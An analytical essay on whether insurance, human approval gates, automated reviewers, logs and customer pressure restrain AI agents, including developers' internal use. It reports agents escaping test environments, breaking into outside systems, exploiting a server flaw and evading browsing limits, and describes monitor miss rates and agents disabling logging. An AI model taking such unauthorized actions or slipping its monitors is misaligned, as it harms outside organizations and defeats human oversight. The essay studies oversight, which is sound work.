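CSIS claims that for many American businesses, an uninsurable activity is effectively forbidden. Its leading example is from 2012, when Western sanctions cut tankers carrying Iranian oil off from liability insurance. Nearly all major ports require that insurance, so ships stopped carrying the oil. But almost nobody has to show an insurance certificate before using a language model. In a survey by the software company ServiceTitan that Rosanes cites, 38% of contractors reported a measurable business impact from AI in 2026, up from 17% in 2025. The exclusions spread during the same period without preventing that growth, though they may reduce use later as policies come up for renewal.

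For the accounting firm, an exclusion can strengthen the case for human approval. The table shows what the approval gate is worth to the firm per return when the exclusion applies to its professional liability policy. Review and delay still cost $8.

| The firm's insurance | Agent errs on 1% of returns | Agent errs on 0.1% of returns |
|---|---|---|
| $500 deductible, premium ignores the gate | $4 | $0.40 |
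| $500 deductible, premium fully reflects the gate | $40 | $4 |
| Exclusion that the firm knows about | $40 | $4 |
| Exclusion that the firm has missed | $4 | $0.40 |

The firm keeps the gate only at the higher error rate, and only if the premium reflects it or the firm knows it has no cover. Insurance restrains autonomy under those conditions. It permits autonomy when the insurer is inattentive or when the agent is reliable enough that the insurer doesn't care about the gate.

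The situation in the last row may be common, since Kenneally says most companies that have lost cover for AI don't know it. A large firm employs people to read its policies, but a small contractor depends on a broker to notice a new form in the renewal papers that removes the cover. If the broker misses it, the contractor will take no more care than an insured one until a claim arrives.

Even a firm that knows it is uninsured may take too little care if its assets, like the A-corp's $1 million, are worth less than the harm it could cause. A small contractor could therefore skip a worthwhile check, and an injured person would then recover only part of the loss.

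Big companies can proceed without an outside insurer. Some set up a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its parent, and Fenwick suggests this for AI risks that the market won't cover. A captive keeps the loss within the company, so the company has the full incentive to take care. AI developers also bear losses themselves because their potential losses exceed the available cover. CSIS cites reports that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for AI risks, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

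For smaller firms, the strongest pressure may come from customers. *What construction companies should know*, from the broker Gallagher, warns that the new exclusion can affect whether a builder complies with its contracts and qualifies to bid. If a hospital insists on full liability cover for a new wing, a builder whose policy has the exclusion may have to negotiate its removal or lose the job. Promising to have an engineer check everything the AI drafts wouldn't solve the problem, because the exclusion applies to checked work too. The builder might do better to promise the insurer that it won't use generative AI on the project.

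## Whether human approval survives more reliable agents

A well-informed insurer would stop paying for a human reviewer once an agent made few enough mistakes, and so would the reviewer's employer. Approval gates could also disappear for reasons largely unrelated to reliability. Reviewers get tired, software can do some of their checking, and an agent can propose more actions in a day than one person can read.

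### Fewer errors, less checking

In the earlier example, a gate at an error rate of 0.1% pays for itself only if an uncaught error costs more than $10,000, assuming the reviewer still catches 80% of the errors. If she catches only 40% once errors become rare, the threshold doubles to $20,000.

She may have good reason to check less. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, models a worker who searches an AI system's draft for a possible error. Another minute of searching is worthwhile as long as the chance of finding the error in that minute, times the minutes the find would save, is more than one. Let *q* be the error rate, *κ* the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *c* the cost of missing it and *R* the cost of repairing it, all three in minutes. The best checking time is then

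*κ* × ln(*q*/*q*†), where *q*† = *κ*/(*c* − *R*).

Checking isn't worthwhile when the error rate is below *q*†. In Lijo's example, checking takes five minutes, repairing an error takes ten, and an undetected error wastes ten hours, so *q*† is about 0.85%.

| Error rate | Best checking time | Errors caught | Drafts with an uncaught error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12 minutes | 92% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
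| 0.5% | None | None | 0.5% |

When the error rate falls from 10% to 2%, the work gets faster but no more accurate, because the worker saves time by checking less. The exact figures depend on how quickly the worker finds errors when checking, and the last column isn't constant under other assumptions.

The worker also has to know the error rate. Lijo tested this with an AI reviewer that checked briefs against company filings. When its instructions understated the error rate tenfold, it checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs. When it had the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. The experiment used one model and no people, but a manager who overestimates an agent could make the same mistake.

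A firm can't safely estimate the error rate from its own approval records, because reviewers can miss errors. In the bank example, finding no errors in 3,000 loan files meant an error rate below 0.1% only if the checkers catch every error. If they catch only 40%, the bank can be confident only that the rate is below 0.25%. A careless reviewer makes an agent look more reliable than it is, which could lead the firm to stop requiring human approval too early.

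### What reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes two ways it causes errors: people overlook problems that the system doesn't flag, and they follow its advice when it is wrong. Complacency is a related problem, in which people don't monitor a system closely enough. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed earlier experiments and found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention. It affected experts as well as novices, and practice alone didn't eliminate it.

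Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found much the same with AI agents. They had 36 programmers work with a coding agent whose code sometimes passed a set of basic checks but contained a hidden error. They had warned the programmers that passing the checks didn't guarantee correct code. The programmers fixed only 28 of 71 hidden errors, and in 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. A firm therefore can't find the bad approvals by asking reviewers how sure they are.

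The time programmers spent on a task was a better guide to whether they fixed the hidden error. They averaged 10.8 minutes when they did and 5.8 minutes when they didn't, though part of the difference is the time the repair took. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the errors and beginners 17%, while experience with AI agents made no detectable difference.

Programmers caught the hidden error in 12 of 24 cases when it came in the task right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when they completed one correct task in between. The samples are small, and the groups had partly different tasks. Still, this is the most worrying result for reliable agents, because if the pattern holds, a failure makes people alert only briefly, and reviewers will go longer between failures as agents improve.

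Reviewers of other kinds of work also miss many errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos and caught 44% of the errors researchers had planted. They caught 55% of the largest errors and 29% of the smallest, so human review may still work fairly well against gross mistakes.

Firms may be able to keep reviewers alert. Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their own results halfway through, and the share of hidden errors they fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice may explain some of the improvement. A firm could similarly plant errors and tell reviewers which ones they missed.

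### Approval fatigue

People who have to approve repeated requests tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts, and the company's figure in August 2026 was 97%.

A high approval rate doesn't by itself show that people have stopped checking. Suppose 3% of an agent's requests are bad. A perfect reviewer would approve 97% of all requests, but a reviewer who rejected 3% at random without reading them would have the same approval rate and catch only 3% of the bad ones. The rise from 93% to 97% may mean that users became more careless or that the agent made fewer bad requests.

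Researchers can distinguish these explanations by planting errors. Anthropic reports that its paid testers blocked about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation for the drop, but testers who click through prompts quickly may also be more likely to reach 50.

Interviews with software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggest some reasons people habitually approve agents' requests. One person paid less attention as the requests became familiar, and another often approved them in a rush to finish something. A third, however, had become more cautious after reading "horror stories" about agents.

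Approval prompts are often poor. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 reports, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt didn't give them enough information to decide. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any commands. Listing the files the script would delete might make such a prompt easier to judge, but making the agent more reliable wouldn't.

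Fewer approval prompts don't necessarily make people stricter. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through a simulated day. Seven of the agent's 18 actions, such as reading private messages or buying a $25 lounge pass, went beyond what the user had asked for.

| How people controlled the agent | Average number of prompts | Unrequested actions approved when prompted |
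|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 18 | 40% |
| A model passed routine actions and asked about the rest | 10 | 46% |
| Set their own rules in advance | 10.9 | 67% |

People asked to approve each action spent about eight seconds on each one. Nearly all of them approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would welcome. Excluding that action, their approval rate was 32%.

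In the third group, people could set "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then usually said yes when the agent asked. Yan assigned some people to this group later and not at random, so the comparison with the other groups is imperfect. Still, many people evidently want an agent to ask first, even when they are likely to say yes.

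### Software in the reviewer's place

Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor now offer a second model that decides which of a coding agent's actions need human approval. The agent can take harmless actions, such as reading a file or working in a sandbox, without review. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) cites an Anthropic figure that sandboxing alone cut approval prompts by 84%. The second model compares each remaining action with what the user asked for. If it blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the job, and the user hears about it only if that fails.

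This leaves the user little to approve. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that, at Cursor, the second model blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of chats have at least one interruption.

A separate model has a clear advantage over an agent that checks itself. OpenAI points out that an agent optimized to finish a task is under pressure to treat an approval requirement as an obstacle. Anthropic also hides the agent's explanations from the reviewing model, so that the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision.

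The second model still has to trade interruptions against missed errors. In Anthropic's tests of an early version, a fast filter wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of real actions that had gone beyond the user's wishes. A slower second check of the flagged actions cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The 17% is based on only 52 actions, so the true rate could be quite different. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who asks an agent to tidy up a code change, for instance, hasn't agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

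A more basic problem is that models tend to make the same mistakes. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two of the ten AI judges it studied. By a standard formula, *n* judges with an average correlation of *ρ* provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones. The ten judges are therefore equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones, so adding reviewers protects a firm much less than their number suggests.

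Suppose an agent makes errors on 1% of its actions, and the model reviewing it misses 10% of errors. If the two fail independently, 0.1% of actions are uncaught errors. If half the agent's errors come from a blind spot the reviewing model shares, the reviewer misses all of those and 10% of the rest, which raises the figure to 0.55%.

Even with better models, an AI reviewer may miss the same errors as the agent it checks. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more correlated among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. A firm can reduce the problem by using a reviewer from another developer or a rule that doesn't depend on any model's judgment, such as a payment limit.

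Anthropic's test gives only weak support for the idea that people catch what the models miss. The software allowed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers stopped six of those. Requiring approval from both the software and the testers would have raised the share of dangerous commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%. A careful engineer working on her own project would probably catch more than the testers did.

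### Two thousand actions a day

Even an alert reviewer has limited time. Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day, and a reviewer needs one minute for each. Reviewing them all would take about 33 hours, which is more than four people can cover in an eight-hour day. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general point that review capacity doesn't grow just because agents can produce more.

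Suppose the agent gets 1% of its 2,000 daily actions wrong, or 20 actions, and a reviewer who spends a full minute on each action catches 80% of the errors she sees. One reviewer can check 480 actions a day at that pace or glance at all 2,000 for about 14 seconds each. The table assumes that a glance catches 13.6% of errors, the share Anthropic's testers caught, that the firm can pick out the 480 riskiest actions, and that these contain three quarters of the errors.

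| What the firm does | Hours of review per day | Errors that get through |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews every action properly | 33 | 4 |
| Glances at every action | 8 | 17 |
| Reviews a random 480 | 8 | 16 |
| Reviews the riskiest 480 | 8 | 8 |
| Slows the agent to 480 actions | 8 | 1 |

Glancing at everything is the worst option, although on paper it is the only one that lets a single reviewer approve every action without slowing the agent down. Slowing the agent down lets through the fewest errors but leaves 1,520 actions undone each day. Grouping actions by risk is the best compromise if the grouping is accurate. Reviewing a random sample catches few errors, but it lets the firm estimate the error rate and notice mistakes in actions it had classed as safe, so it makes sense to spend part of the reviewer's day on this.

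If the agent becomes ten times as reliable, full review still takes 33 hours of work a day but catches only 1.6 errors. Catching each error then takes about 21 hours, up from two. A firm might accept that to prevent a lost database but not a misfiled invoice.

### What logs can and can't replace

A firm may also require human approval because it needs evidence of how it made each decision. Good logs weaken this reason. OpenAI's logs for its coding agent cover users' prompts, approval decisions and network activity, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions*. An auditor could learn more from such a record than from a supervisor's name on an approval form, which doesn't show what the supervisor read before approving. An autonomous agent with good logs can therefore be easier to audit than one that needs human approval.

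Logs are much weaker evidence of why an agent acted than of what it did. According to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. A firm that saves an agent's written reasoning may therefore have a detailed explanation that leaves out what determined the action. If the insurance company's agent refuses a claim, the log can show which photographs and policy terms it retrieved, but perhaps not whether the customer's address influenced the decision.

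A log is also useful only if the agent can't alter it and someone reads it. Anthropic's automated review blocks attempts to disable logging by default, and a firm can go further by storing the log where the agent has no access. Reading the log can wait until a customer complains, so it takes far less work than approving every action in advance. But the money may be gone by then, so a log can replace human approval as evidence of what happened but not as protection against loss.

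### Where gates look durable

Approval also lets people tell an agent what they want, which they will still need to do when agents are more reliable. Users of Claude Code reject far more whole plans than single commands. Anthropic doesn't say why, but a plan can be free of errors and still not be what the user wanted. Required approval for plans, budgets and goals will probably last longer than required approval for each step. The insurance company might trust its agent to calculate every payment and still want a manager to decide whether to offer a loyal customer more than the policy requires.

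Human approval also seems likely to last for rare decisions that have large, irreversible consequences and leave time to think, such as settling a million-dollar claim, changing a live database or choosing treatment for a seriously ill patient. It will probably also last for actions that affect other people. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer who uses automated approval for all his own coding returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' work. Where the law requires a person to confirm a result, as the EU generally does for remote biometric identification, human approval will last as long as the law does, even if the person rarely disagrees with the result.

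Human approval looks least likely to survive for frequent, low-stakes and reversible actions, such as editing code in a sandbox or sorting email. Small insurance payments are harder to undo, but insurers will probably stop requiring approval for them too once errors are rare enough. Approval is also unlikely to survive where a delay of minutes defeats the purpose, as in blocking stolen cards.

The hardest cases are frequent actions that occasionally do great harm, such as dispensing drugs or paying suppliers. People can't carefully check every one, so firms will probably keep human approval for a small share, such as unusually high doses or payments to new accounts, and use fixed limits and delays for the rest.

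## Whether cautious customers restrain AI developers' own use of agents

The most capable AI agents usually run first inside the companies that build them, and some models never go on sale. A customer such as a bank can choose only among the agents that developers have decided to sell. Customers who want approval gates and logs can therefore restrain developers' internal agents only indirectly, through their influence on the developer.

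### How customers could influence a developer

A developer that wants to sell to banks has to build permission settings, logs and automatic checks, which its own staff can then use at little extra cost. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a check of this kind that the company uses in its own tests, a classifier that looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, much as the one in Claude Code blocks dangerous commands, then ends the task and alerts a person.

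But developers sometimes run their own agents without the safeguards they provide to customers. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Claude's instructions said that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic includes in its released models. Leaving them out is standard in such tests, because testers can't measure a model's hacking ability if it refuses to hack.

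Reputation could matter more. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues that responsible companies can use "market-like forces" to get their rivals to follow them. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he recalls asking new recruits to tell the companies they had turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that those companies almost always became more interested in the practice, and that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect. Even in this favorable account, the pressure comes mainly from people a developer wants to hire.

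Insurers have less influence over how the largest developers use agents, because these developers bear much of their own risk. So far, insurers have done more to reassess other companies' coverage than to limit the developers' agents. After OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that agents had escaped from tests, Claims Journal reported that insurers including MSIG, QBE and Beazley were reviewing the cyber policies they sell.

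Customers can also push developers toward fewer safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers complained about how often the models refused requests. After Anthropic turned down the US Defense Department on safety grounds, the department cut its use of Claude and labeled the company a supply chain risk, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* (2026). Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks. Both disputes were about what customers could do with a model, not how developers supervise their own agents, but they give developers reason to doubt that customers will always reward caution.

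### When the developer is its own customer

A developer that uses its own agent both benefits from the agent's work and decides whether the agent needs approval. The developer keeps the whole gain from faster research, but some of the risk falls on outsiders, such as the organizations whose systems Claude entered.

Suppose a developer gives an agent internet access for its research jobs, and one job in 10,000 damages an outsider's system. The damage averages $200,000, and the developer pays a tenth of it. A review that costs $5 per job would stop 80% of these accidents. It would prevent an average of $16 of damage per job but save the developer only $1.60. The review is worth its cost to society, but a developer that considers only its own expenses will skip it.

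Customers also can't easily object, because they can't see most of what happens inside a developer. The US government's new contract terms for AI generally don't cover AI that a contractor uses only internally. When a company's claims agent refuses a valid claim, the customer will often complain within days, but errors in a developer's internal use can stay hidden even from the developer. One of Anthropic's four cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company didn't find it until August, in records that its first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked relevant.

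Some internal models have no outside customers, so cautious buyers cannot restrain their use by refusing to buy them. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" that it had no plans to sell. Its staff used that model and Mythos 5 "heavily" for coding, agentic work and generating data, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic called Model 2 one of many exploratory versions that it trains without intending to release them.

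### How much work developers give their own agents

At the start of 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI made only modest use of agents. By mid-August, the median researcher was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, OpenAI reported in September. In November OpenAI put the figure at $2,400. The heaviest use is up to $23,000 a day, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). OpenAI pays less than list price for its own models, so these figures show how use grew better than they show what it cost.

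Before June, agents at OpenAI's research organization worked fewer total hours than its people. By mid-August, they were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day of human work. If checking took a fifth as long as the work, a researcher with an average share of agents would spend about five hours a day checking.

The agents also needed less help. In October they completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks unaided, double the share in March. People intervened more on longer tasks. Over roughly the first half of the year, more than half of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks involved at least one intervention. Researchers also kept most of the high-level planning for themselves, and human approval seems likely to last longest for that work at other companies too.

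Anthropic's staff had already moved in the same direction in late 2025, when their average number of interventions per Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. A year later, Anthropic said it had reached its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*).

Developers may have gone this far because they have no cautious buyer to satisfy, but another possible reason is the work itself. Much of it is software, which is fairly easy to test and undo, and the developers know the agents better than anyone else because they built them. OpenAI also found that its researchers' use of agents grew faster than that of its other teams. All of these teams share the same customers and legal risks, so the difference must come from something else, such as the tasks or the people. Comparing OpenAI's researchers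 with programmers at a bank would therefore exaggerate the effect of having no outside buyer.

### Why developers held back

Security failures led to OpenAI's clearest acts of restraint. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down the service that ran its training environments and later restored it with more restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. The same agents had broken into Hugging Face, and an unnamed source in Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) said that incident had led to a broader shift in how AI developers think about scaling safely.

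In August, OpenAI found signs that its unreleased Astra model might have critical hacking abilities and moved work on it to more secure environments. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had always promised to act if capabilities outpaced safety, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI was applying its own safety policy, and customers who wanted Astra had to wait.

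The restriction reduced work on Astra much more than it reduced work overall. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59%. Computing for other models rose by 17%, which made up for about 85% of the drop and implies that the total fell by only about 2%. That may be a good result if Astra was the dangerous model, but OpenAI gave up little training to get it.

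Anthropic imposed a broader limit after its own agents misbehaved. In October, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites. It had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, accessed data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits on its browsing tool. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is an example of bounded AI because the company removed a permission instead of relying on the model to behave.

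Security was the obvious reason for the suspension, but the government may have added pressure. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local agencies, and Anthropic notified each of them and briefed the White House. The company was also six weeks from its stock market debut, so it may have wanted to be the first to tell investors about the problem. Customers would presumably have welcomed the suspension, but there is no sign that they asked for it.

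On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed the first stage of training its next models from November to January, to protect them better against theft and improve their alignment, meaning how well their behavior matches what people intend. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he said no incident had prompted the decision and that the aim was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". By contrast, OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September after an internal model got around security safeguards and reached the internet, according to *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026).

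Anthropic seems to have delayed mainly because of its leaders' own views, although other companies' accidents had shaped those views. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei argued for slowing down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its successors and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He urged every leading developer to act as if that incident had happened to it. He also wrote that commercial incentives can spur a "race to the bottom", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that cautious customers will restrain developers enough.

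The delay affects a future model, but another of Anthropic's new rules directly limits what its agents do now. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use it for research on improving later models. If each such model stayed the best for three months, researchers would lose its help for about 15% of that time. Amodei calls the rule an experiment and may extend it. Not all competitors have slowed down with him, and Constantin points out that Google DeepMind had attributed its Gemini model's gains to self-improvement a day earlier.

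### Models that never go on sale

Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic are debating whether to stop releasing their best models and use them only internally. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) is based on conversations with more than two dozen people familiar with the discussions. Many employees no longer believe the strongest models can be released safely, and some want companies to stop training new ones. Researchers and other staff also fear that executives will choose profits over safety.

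Keeping a model internal would stop criminals from buying access to it, but customers would lose the power to refuse it. The risk from the developer's own agents would remain. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills much the same thing, saying that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

Customers would keep some influence if developers sold products made with these models, an option that some insiders favor. For example, a drug company might buy a list of promising molecules without using the model that found them. It could test the molecules and demand its money back if they failed. It couldn't easily learn how many agents had worked on the list, what permissions they had, or whether one of them had broken into a university's server. The company would care a lot about whether the result was reliable, but much less about how the developer controlled its agents.

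### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is one of the few laws that directly address internal use. Its main duties apply to developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Since January 2026, these developers have had to publish a safety framework that covers, among other things, catastrophic risks from using such models internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. They must also summarize their assessments of these internal risks for the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework for the law, according to its *voluntary commitments*.

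The law doesn't cap what an internal agent may do or require an approval gate. It defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but most kinds involve injury, death or catastrophic harm, so Claude's unwanted form submissions probably wouldn't have counted. An equally capable model that took less computing to train would also fall outside the definition of a frontier model.

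The law's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. At list prices, about 420 researchers each using $2,400 of AI a day would reach that amount in one day, so the fine alone won't discourage a large developer. The law may have more effect by protecting certain employees from retaliation when they report catastrophic dangers, because employees can see the internal agents that customers can't.

Amodei wants federal law to go further and require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using it internally. He also wants outside evaluators to work inside each developer with access like an employee's, much as supervisors sometimes work inside banks. Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with such evaluators. If they publish their findings, customers could for the first time compare how carefully developers handle their own agents.

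### The price of lost trust

The best reason to expect customers to restrain developers' internal use of agents is that business customers help pay for the developers' research. A bank that reads about an escaped agent may wonder whether the agent's developer can protect the bank's data, and it can cancel its contract without understanding the agent.

Even a small risk of such cancellations could change a developer's decision. In the example of the research jobs, the $5 review saved the developer only $1.60. Suppose an accident that became widely known would also cost it $1 million in lost contracts. The review would then be worth its cost if one accident in 23 had that effect. At one in ten, it would save the developer $9.60 per job. A developer might therefore take care to protect strangers' systems purely to keep its customers.

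However, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have all reported agents escaping from tests, so a bank that leaves one of them over an escape may switch to another with the same problem. Companies also seem slow to spend less on AI when it disappoints them. In the Sinch survey, most large companies had withdrawn an agent, yet nearly all were increasing their spending.

Developers also get money from investors. Anthropic raised $81 billion when it listed on the stock market on November 19, less than six weeks after disclosing Claude's actions on government websites. Anthropic still needs customers, because investors will eventually want revenue from them, but the money can help it survive a period of lost sales, whether from an accident or from holding back a model.

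Customers probably care most about failures that could hurt them. If a developer's internal agent leaked one bank's files, it would threaten the developer's contracts with every other bank, while a break-in at a little-known company that isn't a customer might cause a week of bad press. That company may most need the developer to keep its agents bounded, but it can't put pressure on the developer by canceling a contract, because it doesn't have one.
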